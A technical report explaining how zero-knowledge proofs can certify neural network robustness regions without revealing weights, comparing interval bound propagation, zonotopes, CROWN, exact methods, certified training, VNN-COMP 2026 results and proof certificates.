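# Zero-knowledge proofs of neural network robustness and safety regions, compared with interval bound propagation and other formal verification methods

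## Background: proving things about a network, and proving them without showing it

Formally verifying a neural network means proving, by mathematically analysing its weights, that its output has a required property for every input in some set. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic technique that lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Together they let a network's owner prove that it has such a property while keeping the weights secret.

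Researchers want to combine verification with zero-knowledge proofs because the people who need assurance about a model often cannot be given its weights. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that has trained a model to predict patients' risk levels from their reported symptoms. Anyone deciding whether to deploy the model wants to know that a typo or a synonym in the report will not change the predicted risk. The usual way to check is to run a verification tool, a program that analyses the weights. The hospital cannot release the weights because they may leak health information about the patients in the training data, which US law protects. Companies also withhold weights for commercial reasons, and an attacker who has the weights can mount stronger attacks. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan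 and colleagues, 2026) notes that verification requires full access to both parameters and inputs, which privacy rules and intellectual property restrict.

The owner's word is a poor substitute for proof. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) describes model swapping, in which a dishonest company uses different models for different customers. An auditor who examined one of those models would learn nothing about the others.

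### The statement to be proved

A feed-forward network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Layer k multiplies the previous layer's output by a matrix of weights Wₖ, adds a vector of biases bₖ, and applies a simple nonlinear function σ to each entry:

zₖ = Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ,  hₖ = σ(zₖ),

where h₀ is the input x. The output f(x) of a network with m layers is zₘ, so the last layer does without σ. In a ReLU network σ(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative entries into zero and leaves the rest alone. A classifier has one output per class and predicts the class with the largest output.

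Most of the properties that people want to prove about such a network fit one form, the region statement:

for all x in R, C f(x) ≤ u.

Here R is a set of inputs, C is a matrix and u is a vector. Each row of C contains the weights for a sum of the outputs, and the matching entry of u is the upper bound on that sum.

Local robustness is the special case in which the prediction must stay the same near a given input x₀. The region R is then a small ball around x₀, usually the set of all inputs whose coordinates are each within ε of the corresponding coordinate of x₀. Suppose the hospital's network has outputs for low, medium and high risk, in that order, and predicts high risk for patient x₀. If C has the rows (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1) and u is zero, the region statement means that neither the low-risk nor the medium-risk output exceeds the high-risk output for any input in the ball. With K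 classes, C has K − 1 rows, one for each class other than the predicted one.

Regions can be much larger than this. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on a yearly contest between verification tools. Most of its problems concern small balls around data samples, or part of a system's state space, as with networks that give aircraft collision-avoidance advice. One set, on safety certificates for controllers, requires proving a property at every point of a bounded state space. A coverage statement is instead a claim about what share of the input space, or of an input distribution, lies in regions where someone has proved the property.

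Testing cannot establish a region statement, because a region contains infinitely many inputs and a network can misbehave between any two that one has tried. Three ReLU neurons are enough. For an input x that is a single number, the function

k · [ReLU(x − a) − 2 ReLU(x − a − δ) + ReLU(x − a − 2δ)]

is zero everywhere except between a and a + 2δ, where it rises to a spike of height kδ. Whatever finite list of test points one chooses, a spike of any height fits into a gap between them. Nor does it help much that real inputs are digital and therefore finite in number. If each of the 784 pixels of a small image may take just three values, there are about 10³⁷⁴ images to try.

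Directed search can also miss the spots that blind sampling misses. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks to give a wrong answer at ten planted inputs each and to behave robustly elsewhere. They then attacked the networks with strong search methods, one of which followed the gradient for 5,000 steps from each of 1,000 starting points. Of the 260 planted counterexamples, 206 were not found by any attack. In the two networks they examined more closely, the pockets of error were very thin. The planted inputs lay on average less than a thousandth of a unit from inputs that the network classified correctly, inside balls of radius 0.5 and 0.2.

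### Proving it without showing the weights

Zero-knowledge proofs go back to the 1980s, when cryptographers began to study protocols that let an untrusted prover guarantee that it performed a computation correctly (Thaler, 2023, *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*). Here the prover is the model's owner, and the verifier is whoever checks the proof. (The literature on network analysis often uses "verifier" for the software, which this report calls a verification tool.) Both parties know the statement, but only the prover knows the witness, the secret data that makes the statement true. For a region statement, the witness consists of the weights and intermediate results of the analysis.

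Before proving anything, the owner publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the weights. A commitment is hiding, meaning that it reveals nothing about the weights, and binding, meaning that the owner cannot later produce different weights that match it. Binding prevents model swapping, because if every customer holds the same commitment, every proof concerns the same network.

In the set-up of Zhong and colleagues, the input x₀, the radius ε, the matrix C, the vector u, the commitments and the network's architecture are all public. The owner then claims to know weights that match the commitment and satisfy the region statement. The proof of this claim carries three guarantees:

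- Completeness: if the prover has a valid witness and follows the protocol, the verifier accepts.
- Soundness: a dishonest prover cannot, except with negligible probability, get a false statement accepted.
- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns nothing about the witness beyond the fact that the prover has one.

Many practical systems guarantee soundness only against provers with limited computing power. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Privacy-Preserving Digital Payment Systems* (2025) explains that these are, strictly speaking, "arguments", though nearly everyone calls them proofs. Some protocols require the prover and verifier to exchange messages. In a non-interactive proof, the prover sends a single message that anyone can check later.

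Randomness lets a verifier check a calculation on numbers it never sees. Matrix multiplication is a simple example. To check that A = BC without multiplying B by C again, a verifier who can see the matrices picks a random vector r and compares Ar with B(Cr), which takes far less work. If A is wrong, the two sides agree with probability at most 1/p, where p is the size of the number system. With p around 2²⁵⁴, that never happens in practice. A verifier who holds only commitments cannot compute Ar, so the prover encodes each matrix as a polynomial and commits to that. A random challenge then reduces the matrix equation to an equation between a few values of these polynomials. The prover masks the values so that they reveal nothing about the matrices, and shows that they agree with the commitments. This method handles a network's weights and biases efficiently, since they enter the computation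 only through multiplication and addition.

ReLU is harder to handle because zero-knowledge proofs use arithmetic in a finite field, typically the integers modulo a large prime, which has no natural "less than". Modulo 101, for instance, −1 and 100 are the same number. A proof therefore can't directly check whether z is negative or whether one bound is below another.

Lookup arguments avoid this problem. The prover commits to a list of values and proves that each appears in a public table, without showing which entry it matches. If the table contains all pairs (z, max(0, z)), the lookup proves that the prover applied ReLU correctly. If it contains the whole numbers from l to r, the lookup is a range proof, which shows that every hidden value lies between l and r. A range proof can also establish that a ≤ b, by showing that b − a lies between zero and some agreed maximum. Large ranges would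 need enormous tables, but a number can be split into smaller pieces. *PoneglyphDB* (2024), a system for proving the answers to database queries, splits a 64-bit number into eight bytes and reuses one small table for all of them.

Tables and finite fields require whole numbers, but weights are fractions. Quantisation replaces each real number x with a whole number q close to x · S, where S is a fixed scaling factor. With S = 1,000, the weight 0.737 becomes 737 and the input 0.513 becomes 513. Their product, 378,081, is at a scale of 1,000,000, so the prover divides it by 1,000 and rounds down to 378 to return to the original scale. The prover must also prove this step, using an arithmetic proof that 378,081 = 1,000 × 378 + 81 and a range proof that the remainder 81 lies between 0 and 999. Without the range proof, a dishonest prover could choose any result and then pick a remainder that makes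 the equation hold.

Rounding of this kind loses a little precision at each step, and *Zero-Knowledge AI Inference with High Precision* (2025) identifies this as a weakness of existing systems. Quantisation is the usual practice, but cryptography does not require it.

### Two meanings of soundness and completeness

Researchers in program analysis also use the words "sound" and "complete", but with different meanings. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verification tool as sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property true. These definitions concern mathematics and software, and neither involves a dishonest party. This report uses "proof soundness" for the cryptographic guarantee and "analysis soundness" for the guarantee about the tool.

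A verifier who accepts the proof learns that the prover knows both weights that match the commitment and intermediate bounds that satisfy a certain list of equations and inequalities. A separate argument must show that this list implies the region statement. If that argument is wrong, the region statement may be false even when the cryptographic proof is valid.

Zhou and colleagues found such errors when they ran four leading verification tools on their planted counterexamples. Three of the tools, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou, "verified" false properties. The cause of Marabou's errors is unknown. On one network with nine planted counterexamples, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, each with one of its two search strategies, missed all nine and reported the properties as verified, because of a fault in a software library they shared. The network contained an average-pooling layer,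 which slides a window across an image and replaces the pixels in it with their mean. The library treated each step of the window as equal to the window's width, which was wrong for this network, so it computed wrong bounds without any warning. If an owner had turned that calculation, line by line, into a zero-knowledge proof, the result would have had proof soundness but not analysis soundness. Every equation would hold and an honest verifier would rightly accept the proof, but the network would still fail at the planted input.

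The developers have since fixed this bug, but verification tools still produce errors. At the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues recorded at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample for eight of the thirteen tools. The counts for those eight ranged from one for the winner, α,β-CROWN, to 955 for an early prototype.

Even a flawless analysis may apply to a different version of the network from the one deployed. Most tools analyse an ideal network that calculates with exact real numbers. Szász and colleagues proved that a guarantee for this ideal network need not hold for the deployed program, whose floating-point sums depend on the order of the additions. A zero-knowledge proof adds a third version, the quantised network. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that although their proof shows that the quantised constraints hold, they have not established that these constraints imply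 robustness, even for the quantised network.

Completeness also has different meanings in verification and cryptography. A network may be robust around x₀ even though an incomplete verification tool's bounds are too loose to show it. The owner then has no valid witness and cannot produce a proof. This is consistent with cryptographic completeness, which guarantees success only for a prover who has a witness. A missing proof is therefore weak evidence that a network is not robust.

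### A proof about one output and a proof about a region

Most work on zero-knowledge proofs for machine learning has had a more modest aim. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) sorts the field into proofs of training, testing and inference. A proof of inference shows that a returned prediction y is what the committed model outputs on the declared input x. The equation is f(x) − y = 0, where x and y are public and the weights are the witness. Such a proof assures a customer that the provider ran the promised model rather than a cheaper one.

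A proof of inference gives no assurance about any input other than the one it covers, so a thousand such proofs verify only a thousand test results. A proof of testing, which certifies the model's accuracy on a declared test set, is likewise limited to the inputs in that set. Neither kind of proof rules out a spike in the network's output between the tested inputs.

The customer needs both kinds of proof, however. A region proof covers only the committed network and doesn't force the owner to use that network when a patient's data arrive. If each prediction comes with a proof of inference against the same commitment, the customer knows that the network with the proved property produced it. The cryptographic parts are much the same in both cases, but the witness differs. For inference, the prover needs only the values that one input produces at each neuron, whereas for a region it needs bounds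 on every neuron that hold for all inputs in the region, which a verification tool has to find first.

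## How interval bound propagation and other verification methods cover a whole region

A verification tool calculates with a whole region of inputs at once. It starts from a simple description of the region, such as a lower and an upper bound on each input, and computes for each layer a set that contains every value the neurons can take. These sets may also include values that the network cannot produce. If every output in the final set satisfies the property, then so does every real output. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive, because the violation may occur only at outputs that no input in the region produces.

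This style of reasoning comes from program analysis, where it is called abstract interpretation. According to Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, descriptions that also record how neurons depend on one another can prove more than separate bounds on each neuron, but they need far more computation and memory.

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to compare the main methods. The inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and

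z₁ = x₁ + x₂,  z₂ = x₁ − x₂,  y = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂).

The subscripts here number neurons, not layers. The largest value of y in this region is 2, which occurs whenever x₁ = 1. Suppose the owner wants to prove that y ≤ 3.5 and that y ≤ 2.5. Both claims are true, but some methods cannot prove them.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives each neuron an interval and ignores all connections between neurons. The formulas are simplest in terms of an interval's centre c and radius r, so that the interval runs from c − r to c + r. For a ball around an input x₀, the centre is x₀ and every radius is ε. A linear layer with weights W and biases b changes them to

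c′ = Wc + b,  r′ = |W| r,

where |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. For the ReLU that follows, the tool takes the two ends L = c′ − r′ and U = c′ + r′ and applies ReLU to each. The midpoint and half-width of the new interval then go into the next layer.

Analysis soundness can be proved one layer at a time. Suppose the values h entering a layer lie in their intervals, so that |hⱼ − cⱼ| ≤ rⱼ for every j. The i-th output of the linear step differs from c′ᵢ by the sum of Wᵢⱼ(hⱼ − cⱼ) over j. The absolute value of this difference is at most the sum of |Wᵢⱼ| rⱼ, which is r′ᵢ. Since ReLU never decreases as its input grows, L ≤ z ≤ U implies ReLU(L) ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ ReLU(U). The values leaving the layer therefore lie in their intervals too, and the same argument applies to each later layer up to the output. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but it still holds with rounding if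 the program always rounds lower ends down and upper ends up.

To prove a region statement C f(x) ≤ u, the tool multiplies C into the last layer and checks that the resulting upper bounds are no larger than u. Bounding the outputs first and then combining them would give looser bounds. For example, if a hidden neuron h lies between 0 and 2 and the two outputs are h and h + 1, the multiplication shows that the first output minus the second is always −1. Separate bounds of [0, 2] and [1, 3] show only that this difference is at most 1.

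In the example, both inputs have centre 0 and radius 1, so z₁ and z₂ have centre 0 and radius 2. ReLU turns [−2, 2] into [0, 2], and adding the two intervals gives y ≤ 4, so IBP proves neither claim.

The bound on each hidden neuron is exact. At the input (1, 1), z₁ reaches 2, and at (1, −1), z₂ reaches 2. IBP's output bound is loose because it adds these two maximums, even though no single input produces both.

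This loss can grow quickly with depth. Let W be the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), divided by √2. Applying W twice returns every point to where it started, but interval bound propagation multiplies the radii by |W| twice, which turns (1, 1) into (2, 2). After ten such pairs of layers, the true set is unchanged, but the computed intervals are 1,024 times too wide. The same growth can occur with ReLUs between the layers, because large enough biases keep every value positive and the ReLUs then have no effect.

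One remedy is to cut the region into pieces and run IBP on each. In a strip where x₂ runs from s to s + w, z₁ ≤ 1 + s + w and z₂ ≤ 1 − s, so y ≤ 2 + w. Two strips of width 1 give y ≤ 3, and four strips of width ½ give y ≤ 2.5, which proves both claims. But this can produce too many pieces when a network has many inputs. Halving the range of every pixel in a 784-pixel image produces about 10²³⁶ pieces.

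### Zonotopes

A zonotope retains the dependence on shared inputs that IBP discards. It represents each value as a centre plus a weighted sum of noise variables e₁, e₂, …, each ranging from −1 to 1. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the set of all points Ge + c, where G is a matrix of coefficients and c is the centre. A linear layer with weights W and bias b transforms the zonotope exactly, turning G into WG and c into Wc + b. The range of any value is its centre plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients.

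Only ReLU causes a loss, and only at an unstable neuron, one whose input interval contains values on both sides of zero. At a stable neuron, ReLU either changes nothing or always outputs zero. At an unstable one, the tool covers the bent curve with a sloping band and adds a new noise variable for the position within the band:

ReLU(z) = λz + μ + μe, with λ = U/(U − L) and μ = −λL/2.

For an interval of [−2, 2], both λ and μ are ½.

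In the example, x₁ = e₁ and x₂ = e₂, so z₁ = e₁ + e₂ and z₂ = e₁ − e₂. Adding the two bands gives

y = e₁ + 1 + e₃/2 + e₄/2.

The variable e₂ cancels, and y lies between −1 and 3. This proves y ≤ 3.5 but not y ≤ 2.5. IBP gives a tighter lower bound, y ≥ 0, so zonotope bounds are not always tighter.

Any band that contains the whole ReLU curve is sound. Athavale and colleagues work through the same small network with inputs between 0 and 1, and use a band for z₂ that is twice as high as necessary. They obtain y ≤ 3, which is correct but less precise than the y ≤ 2.5 that the narrowest band with that slope would give.

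### Linear bound propagation

CROWN, which Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, bounds each ReLU between two straight lines that need not be parallel. For an unstable neuron,

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ U(z − L)/(U − L),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU curve. With L = −2 and U = 2 it is z/2 + 1.

The tool then works backwards from the output, a procedure that Zhong and colleagues set out in detail because their own system builds on CROWN. Suppose it has already shown that the quantity of interest is at most Ah + d, where h = ReLU(z) is the output of some layer. It replaces each ReLU by one of its two lines. A positive entry of A calls for the upper line and a negative entry for the lower line, since multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality. Let s and t be the slopes and intercepts of the upper lines, s′ and t′ those of the lower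 lines, and A₊ and A₋ the positive and negative parts of A. The replacement is

d ← d + A₊t + A₋t′,  A ← A₊ diag(s) + A₋ diag(s′),

where diag(s) is the matrix with s on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The bound is now in terms of z. Substituting z = Wh + b, where h now stands for the layer before, gives

d ← d + Ab,  A ← AW.

These two steps alternate until the bound is in terms of the input x. Over a ball of radius ε around x₀, the largest value of Ax + d is Ax₀ + ε|A|1 + d, where 1 is a vector of ones.

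In the example, A starts as (1, 1). Both entries are positive, so both neurons take the upper line:

y ≤ (z₁/2 + 1) + (z₂/2 + 1) = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

Here x₂ cancels before the tool computes any worst case. CROWN proves y ≤ 3.5, but neither it nor the zonotope proves y ≤ 2.5. Choosing α = 0 for the lower lines also gives y ≥ 0.

The lines for each neuron depend on its L and U, so the tool has to run the backward procedure for every hidden layer before running it for the output. CROWN-IBP, a variant that needs less computation, takes the hidden layers' bounds from IBP and works backwards only from the output. α-CROWN uses more computation to tighten the result, adjusting the lower slopes by gradient ascent. Every α from 0 to 1 gives a valid line, so the bound stays valid even if a poor search makes it looser. In the example, the search cannot improve on 3 because the upper bound on y does not use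 the lower lines.

### Exact methods

A ReLU network becomes a linear function once one has fixed the side of zero on which each neuron's input lies. The example has four cases:

- If z₁ and z₂ are both at least zero, y = z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ ≤ 2.
- If only z₁ is positive, y = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2.
- If only z₂ is positive, y = x₁ − x₂ ≤ 2.
- If neither is positive, y = 0.

The maximum is therefore exactly 2, which proves both claims. The case split needs the substitution, because intervals alone still give y ≤ 4 when both neurons are positive.

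With k unstable neurons there can be 2ᵏ cases, and exact methods differ in how they avoid checking all of them. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers combine logical search with arithmetic. To prove y ≤ 2.5, a solver looks for an input with y > 2.5. It guesses which side some neurons are on, and when a set of guesses leads to a contradiction, it records that set to avoid trying it again. NeuralSAT, one of the tools whose errors came up earlier, works this way.

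Mixed-integer programming hands the problem to a general optimiser instead. Each unstable neuron gets a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and its output h must satisfy

h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ Ua,  h ≤ z − L(1 − a).

Setting a = 1 forces h = z, and a = 0 forces h = 0. The optimiser often first lets a take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem linear and easy to solve. With L = −2 and U = 2, adding the last two constraints gives 2h ≤ z + 2, so h ≤ z/2 + 1. This is CROWN's upper line again, and the relaxed problem has the same maximum of 3.

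Branch and bound makes a fast method exact by splitting into cases only where the method's bound is too weak. To prove y ≤ 2.5, the tool starts with CROWN's bound of 3 and splits on the sign of z₁. If z₁ ≤ 0, then y ≤ z₂/2 + 1 ≤ 2, which proves that branch. If z₁ ≥ 0, the bound is still 3, so the tool splits again on the sign of z₂, and the bound is 2 in both halves. The proof has three final branches instead of four, and on large networks this kind of reduction determines whether a proof is feasible.

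| Method | Upper bound on y | y ≤ 3.5 | y ≤ 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 4 | not proved | not proved |
| IBP on four strips | 2.5 | proved | proved |
| Zonotope | 3 | proved | not proved |
| CROWN | 3 | proved | not proved |
| Splitting on both neurons | 2 | proved | proved |

### What the methods cost

IBP needs two matrix-vector products per layer, one for the centres and one for the radii, so it takes about twice the work of running the network on a single input. For m layers of n neurons, the total work grows as mn².

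CROWN multiplies whole matrices. To bound layer k, it computes about k products of n × n matrices, each of which takes about n³ multiplications. It repeats this for every layer, so a network with m layers takes O(m²n³) multiplications in total. With ten layers of 1,000 neurons, IBP takes about 20 million multiplications, whereas CROWN takes about 90 billion for its upper and lower bounds together. The difference matters even more to an owner who wants a zero-knowledge proof, because proving a calculation takes far more computation than doing it.

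Exact verification is NP-hard, a result that Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, trace to 2017 work by Guy Katz and colleagues. No known method solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in time that grows polynomially with its size. Writing a logic puzzle called 3-SAT as a network shows why verification is this hard. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true. For inputs of exactly 0 or 1, the neuron ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if this clause is false and 0 if it is true. One output of the network is 1 minus the sum of all such neurons, so it equals 1 only if every clause is true. A second output adds up ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over the inputs x, which gives zero only if every input is exactly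 0 or 1. The puzzle has a solution if and only if some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0, so a tool that could always settle that question quickly would solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

This is the worst case, and tools often do much better. The 2026 verification competition included 100 networks built from random 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables. According to Ladner and colleagues, four tools solved all of them.

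### Training networks to suit the bounds

IBP gives loose bounds on most networks, but developers can train a network to have tight ones. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a measure of how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples. For robustness, the developer wants to reduce the worst loss anywhere in a ball around each example. That worst loss takes too much computation to calculate exactly, but developers can bound it from below or above. Searching the ball for a damaging input gives a lower bound, and adversarial training trains the network on the inputs found this way. IBP gives an upper bound, which certified training reduces.

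Sven Gowal and colleagues introduced certified training with IBP in 2018. As Kaulen and colleagues recount, their method minimised

κ · (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) · (IBP loss),

and lowered κ from 1 to 0 during training. It also had to increase ε gradually, over hundreds of passes through the data, to keep training stable.

The two-neuron example shows why a loose bound can work so well here. IBP's bound of 4 includes a contribution from x₂ through each neuron, even though x₂ does not affect the true maximum. Training that penalises the bound pushes the weights on x₂ towards zero. Once they are zero, z₁ and z₂ both equal x₁, and the same IBP method gives y ≤ 2, which is exact for the new network.

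Training with tighter bounds than IBP's produces worse networks. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, report two explanations from earlier research. One is that tighter relaxations make the loss discontinuous and harder to minimise. The other is that IBP training produces networks whose bounds stay tight from layer to layer, while training with other relaxations does not.

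Making a network easier to verify can reduce its accuracy. Removing x₂ from the example also changes what the network computes. At the input (0, 1), the original outputs 1 and the new network outputs 0. If the right answer depends on x₂, the new network will get it wrong. Kaulen and colleagues say that certified networks generally do far worse than conventional ones on unperturbed data.

Ladner and colleagues' report on the 2026 competition includes results that show how large the problem is for some of the best certified image classifiers. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a tool has proved local robustness. The tool was α,β-CROWN, limited to 1,000 seconds per image.

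| Data and radius ε | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

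Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so even the largest radius here allows a change of only 8 steps. The CIFAR-10 classifier certified at that radius misclassifies more than four images in ten. At radius 2/255, the wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the narrower one. But because some images are undecided, its true share of robust images could be anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6%, so it may be the more robust of the two.

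These six networks come from MTL-IBP, a training method whose loss is a weighted average of the IBP loss and the adversarial loss. Another leading method, SABR, runs IBP on a small box around an adversarial input instead of on the whole ball. Neither loss is a true upper bound on the worst-case loss, but this doesn't weaken the guarantee, which comes from the verification tool that analyses the trained network.

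Recent advances look smaller when every method is well tuned, especially at larger radii. Most earlier papers compared methods at a single setting, although each method can trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues instead used an automated search to find the best available trade-offs for each method. They found that many published settings were poorly tuned, and better ones achieved a new state of the art. SABR was generally better where ordinary accuracy was high, while MTL-IBP gave stronger certified results, so no method was best throughout.

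Melis and colleagues have since achieved higher certified accuracy on several standard tests. Their method, AD-CERT, first trains a "teacher" network adversarially. The network to be certified then learns to match the teacher's outputs, even on adversarial inputs, while an IBP loss keeps its bounds tight. In a like-for-like comparison, certified accuracy was up to 5.4 percentage points higher when the network copied the teacher's outputs than when it copied the teacher's internal features.

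### What the tools can prove in 2026

The leading tools combine linear bound propagation with branch and bound, and run on graphics processors. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that this was already true in the 2025 competition, which α,β-CROWN won by solving 2,575 problems. It won again in 2026, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track by proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The problem sets differed between the two years, so the totals do not measure progress.

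Vibecheck came second in 2026, solving 3,108 problems. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. Ladner and colleagues recorded no incorrect results for it.

Two simpler entrants show roughly what the fast methods achieve alone. SuperSimple, which uses CROWN and α-CROWN without any splitting, proved 544 properties. Agate, which uses IBP and splits the input region, proved 254. Their relative strengths were consistent with splitting requiring more computation as the number of inputs grows. On networks for aircraft collision avoidance, which have five inputs, Agate proved 85 properties and SuperSimple 54, out of 139 that the best tools proved. On malware classifiers with about 4,000 inputs, SuperSimple proved 120 out of 121 and Agate none. This was not a controlled comparison, since Agate is an early prototype. SuperSimple's total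 also understates what CROWN can prove, because the proposers of several problem sets had removed the cases that CROWN could prove easily.

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems on VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of these problems allow only a single pixel to change. On two small vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, it solved 123 of 200 problems. Another tool, ACT, reported all 200 as proved. Ladner and colleagues caution that the transformer set contains hardly any false properties, so it may not expose a tool that wrongly declares properties true. α,β-CROWN also solved 38 of 60 problems taken from the certified networks in the table above, where problems on which it had previously run out of time were deliberately included.

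Some of the remaining computation is repeated. When a tool splits a region into thousands of pieces, it analyses the same network thousands of times, and each time it recomputes which neurons depend on which. Singh and colleagues built a system, Scepter, that works out these dependencies once for a given architecture and generates a program that can be reused with any weights and any input region. They proved that in exact arithmetic the program gives the same bounds as the original analysis. They used Scepter to run DeepPoly, a close relative of CROWN, on a version of VGG-16 with 13.6 million neurons. The largest network that any competing implementation of DeepPoly completed had about 968,000 neurons.

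Scepter computes bounds faster but does not make them tighter, so finishing the analysis on a large network does not mean that the bounds are tight enough to prove anything. The speed helps when the tool can split the region. With a limit of 25 seconds per problem, Scepter proved 68 properties for which the same splitting procedure timed out using auto_LiRPA, the library behind α,β-CROWN.

After a successful run, all these tools usually output a single word indicating that the property holds. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require a proof as well, which others could check without trusting the tool.

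## Proof certificates, and checking them without seeing the system

Anyone who has the network can check a verification tool's counterexample by running the network on that input, but no single input can confirm that a property holds throughout a region. Zero-knowledge proofs have the same difficulty, because they show that a witness exists, whereas a claim about a region concerns every input in it.

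A certificate solves both problems. It is a finite record from which the property follows, and a simple program called the checker can confirm that the record is valid. For IBP, the certificate can be the list of intervals, and the checker confirms that each layer's intervals follow from those of the layer before. For exact methods, it is usually a refutation tree, which records how the tool split the problem into cases and why none of them contains a counterexample. The proof for each case is often a short list of numbers whose existence Farkas' lemma guarantees.

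### Farkas' lemma

Farkas' lemma concerns systems of linear inequalities Ax ≤ b. Such a system has no solution if and only if there is a vector λ of non-negative multipliers with

Aᵀλ = 0 and bᵀλ < 0.

Take the two-neuron network from the previous section, where x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1 and the owner wants to prove that y ≤ 2.5. When z₁ and z₂ are both at least zero, y = 2x₁. A counterexample in this case would have to satisfy

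x₁ ≤ 1 and −2x₁ ≤ −2.5.

Multiplying the first inequality by 2 and adding the second gives 0 ≤ −0.5. This is false, so the multipliers 2 and 1 certify that there is no counterexample.

Checking a certificate requires only the easy direction of the lemma. If some x satisfied Ax ≤ b, then 0 = λᵀAx ≤ λᵀb < 0, which is impossible. The harder direction guarantees that the multipliers λ exist whenever the system has no solution. Proving that no x satisfies the system therefore becomes proving that a suitable λ exists, which a zero-knowledge proof can do.

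Branch and bound needed three cases to prove y ≤ 2.5, so the full certificate is a tree with three leaves. Here h₂ is ReLU(z₂).

| Case | Inequalities that a counterexample must satisfy | Multipliers | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ ≤ 0 | −h₂ ≤ −2.5; h₂ − x₁/2 + x₂/2 ≤ 1; x₁ ≤ 1; −x₂ ≤ 1 | 1, 1, ½, ½ | 0 ≤ −0.5 |
| z₁ ≥ 0, z₂ ≤ 0 | −x₁ − x₂ ≤ −2.5; x₁ ≤ 1; x₂ ≤ 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 ≤ −0.5 |
| z₁ ≥ 0, z₂ ≥ 0 | −2x₁ ≤ −2.5; x₁ ≤ 1 | 1, 2 | 0 ≤ −0.5 |

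The checker also confirms that every split has both branches, so that no input is left out. The second inequality in the top row is CROWN's upper line for z₂, which is valid only if z₂ lies between −2 and 2, so the checker must confirm those bounds too.

### Why the search can stay outside the cryptography

Finding a certificate takes much more work than checking one, because the certificate leaves out the tool's failed attempts. Marabou was the first network verification tool to produce such proofs. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes Marabou's checker as mostly walking through a tree and computing linear combinations, with no division. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that, for a single set of multipliers, checking time grows only linearly with the number of non-zero entries in A and the length of the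 numbers involved.

An owner can therefore run the search as ordinary software, using floating-point arithmetic and graphics processors, and apply cryptography only to the check. Nobody has to trust the search, because a correct checker rejects any invalid certificate, including one produced by a bug in the search.

Certificates can still be very long. If every true property of a network had a certificate of polynomial size, NP would equal coNP, which would settle a major open problem. Marabou's trees can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Some of this length is avoidable. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports an algorithm that shortened proofs by 37% to 82% on average and reduced checking time by 30% to 88%.

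### Certificates for neural networks

A checker helps only if it is more trustworthy than the tool it checks. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's original checker is part of Marabou. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues rewrote the checker in Imandra, a programming language that is also a theorem prover, and proved that the certificates the new version accepts are correct (*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, 2025). A sceptic now has to trust Imandra instead of Marabou and its original checker.

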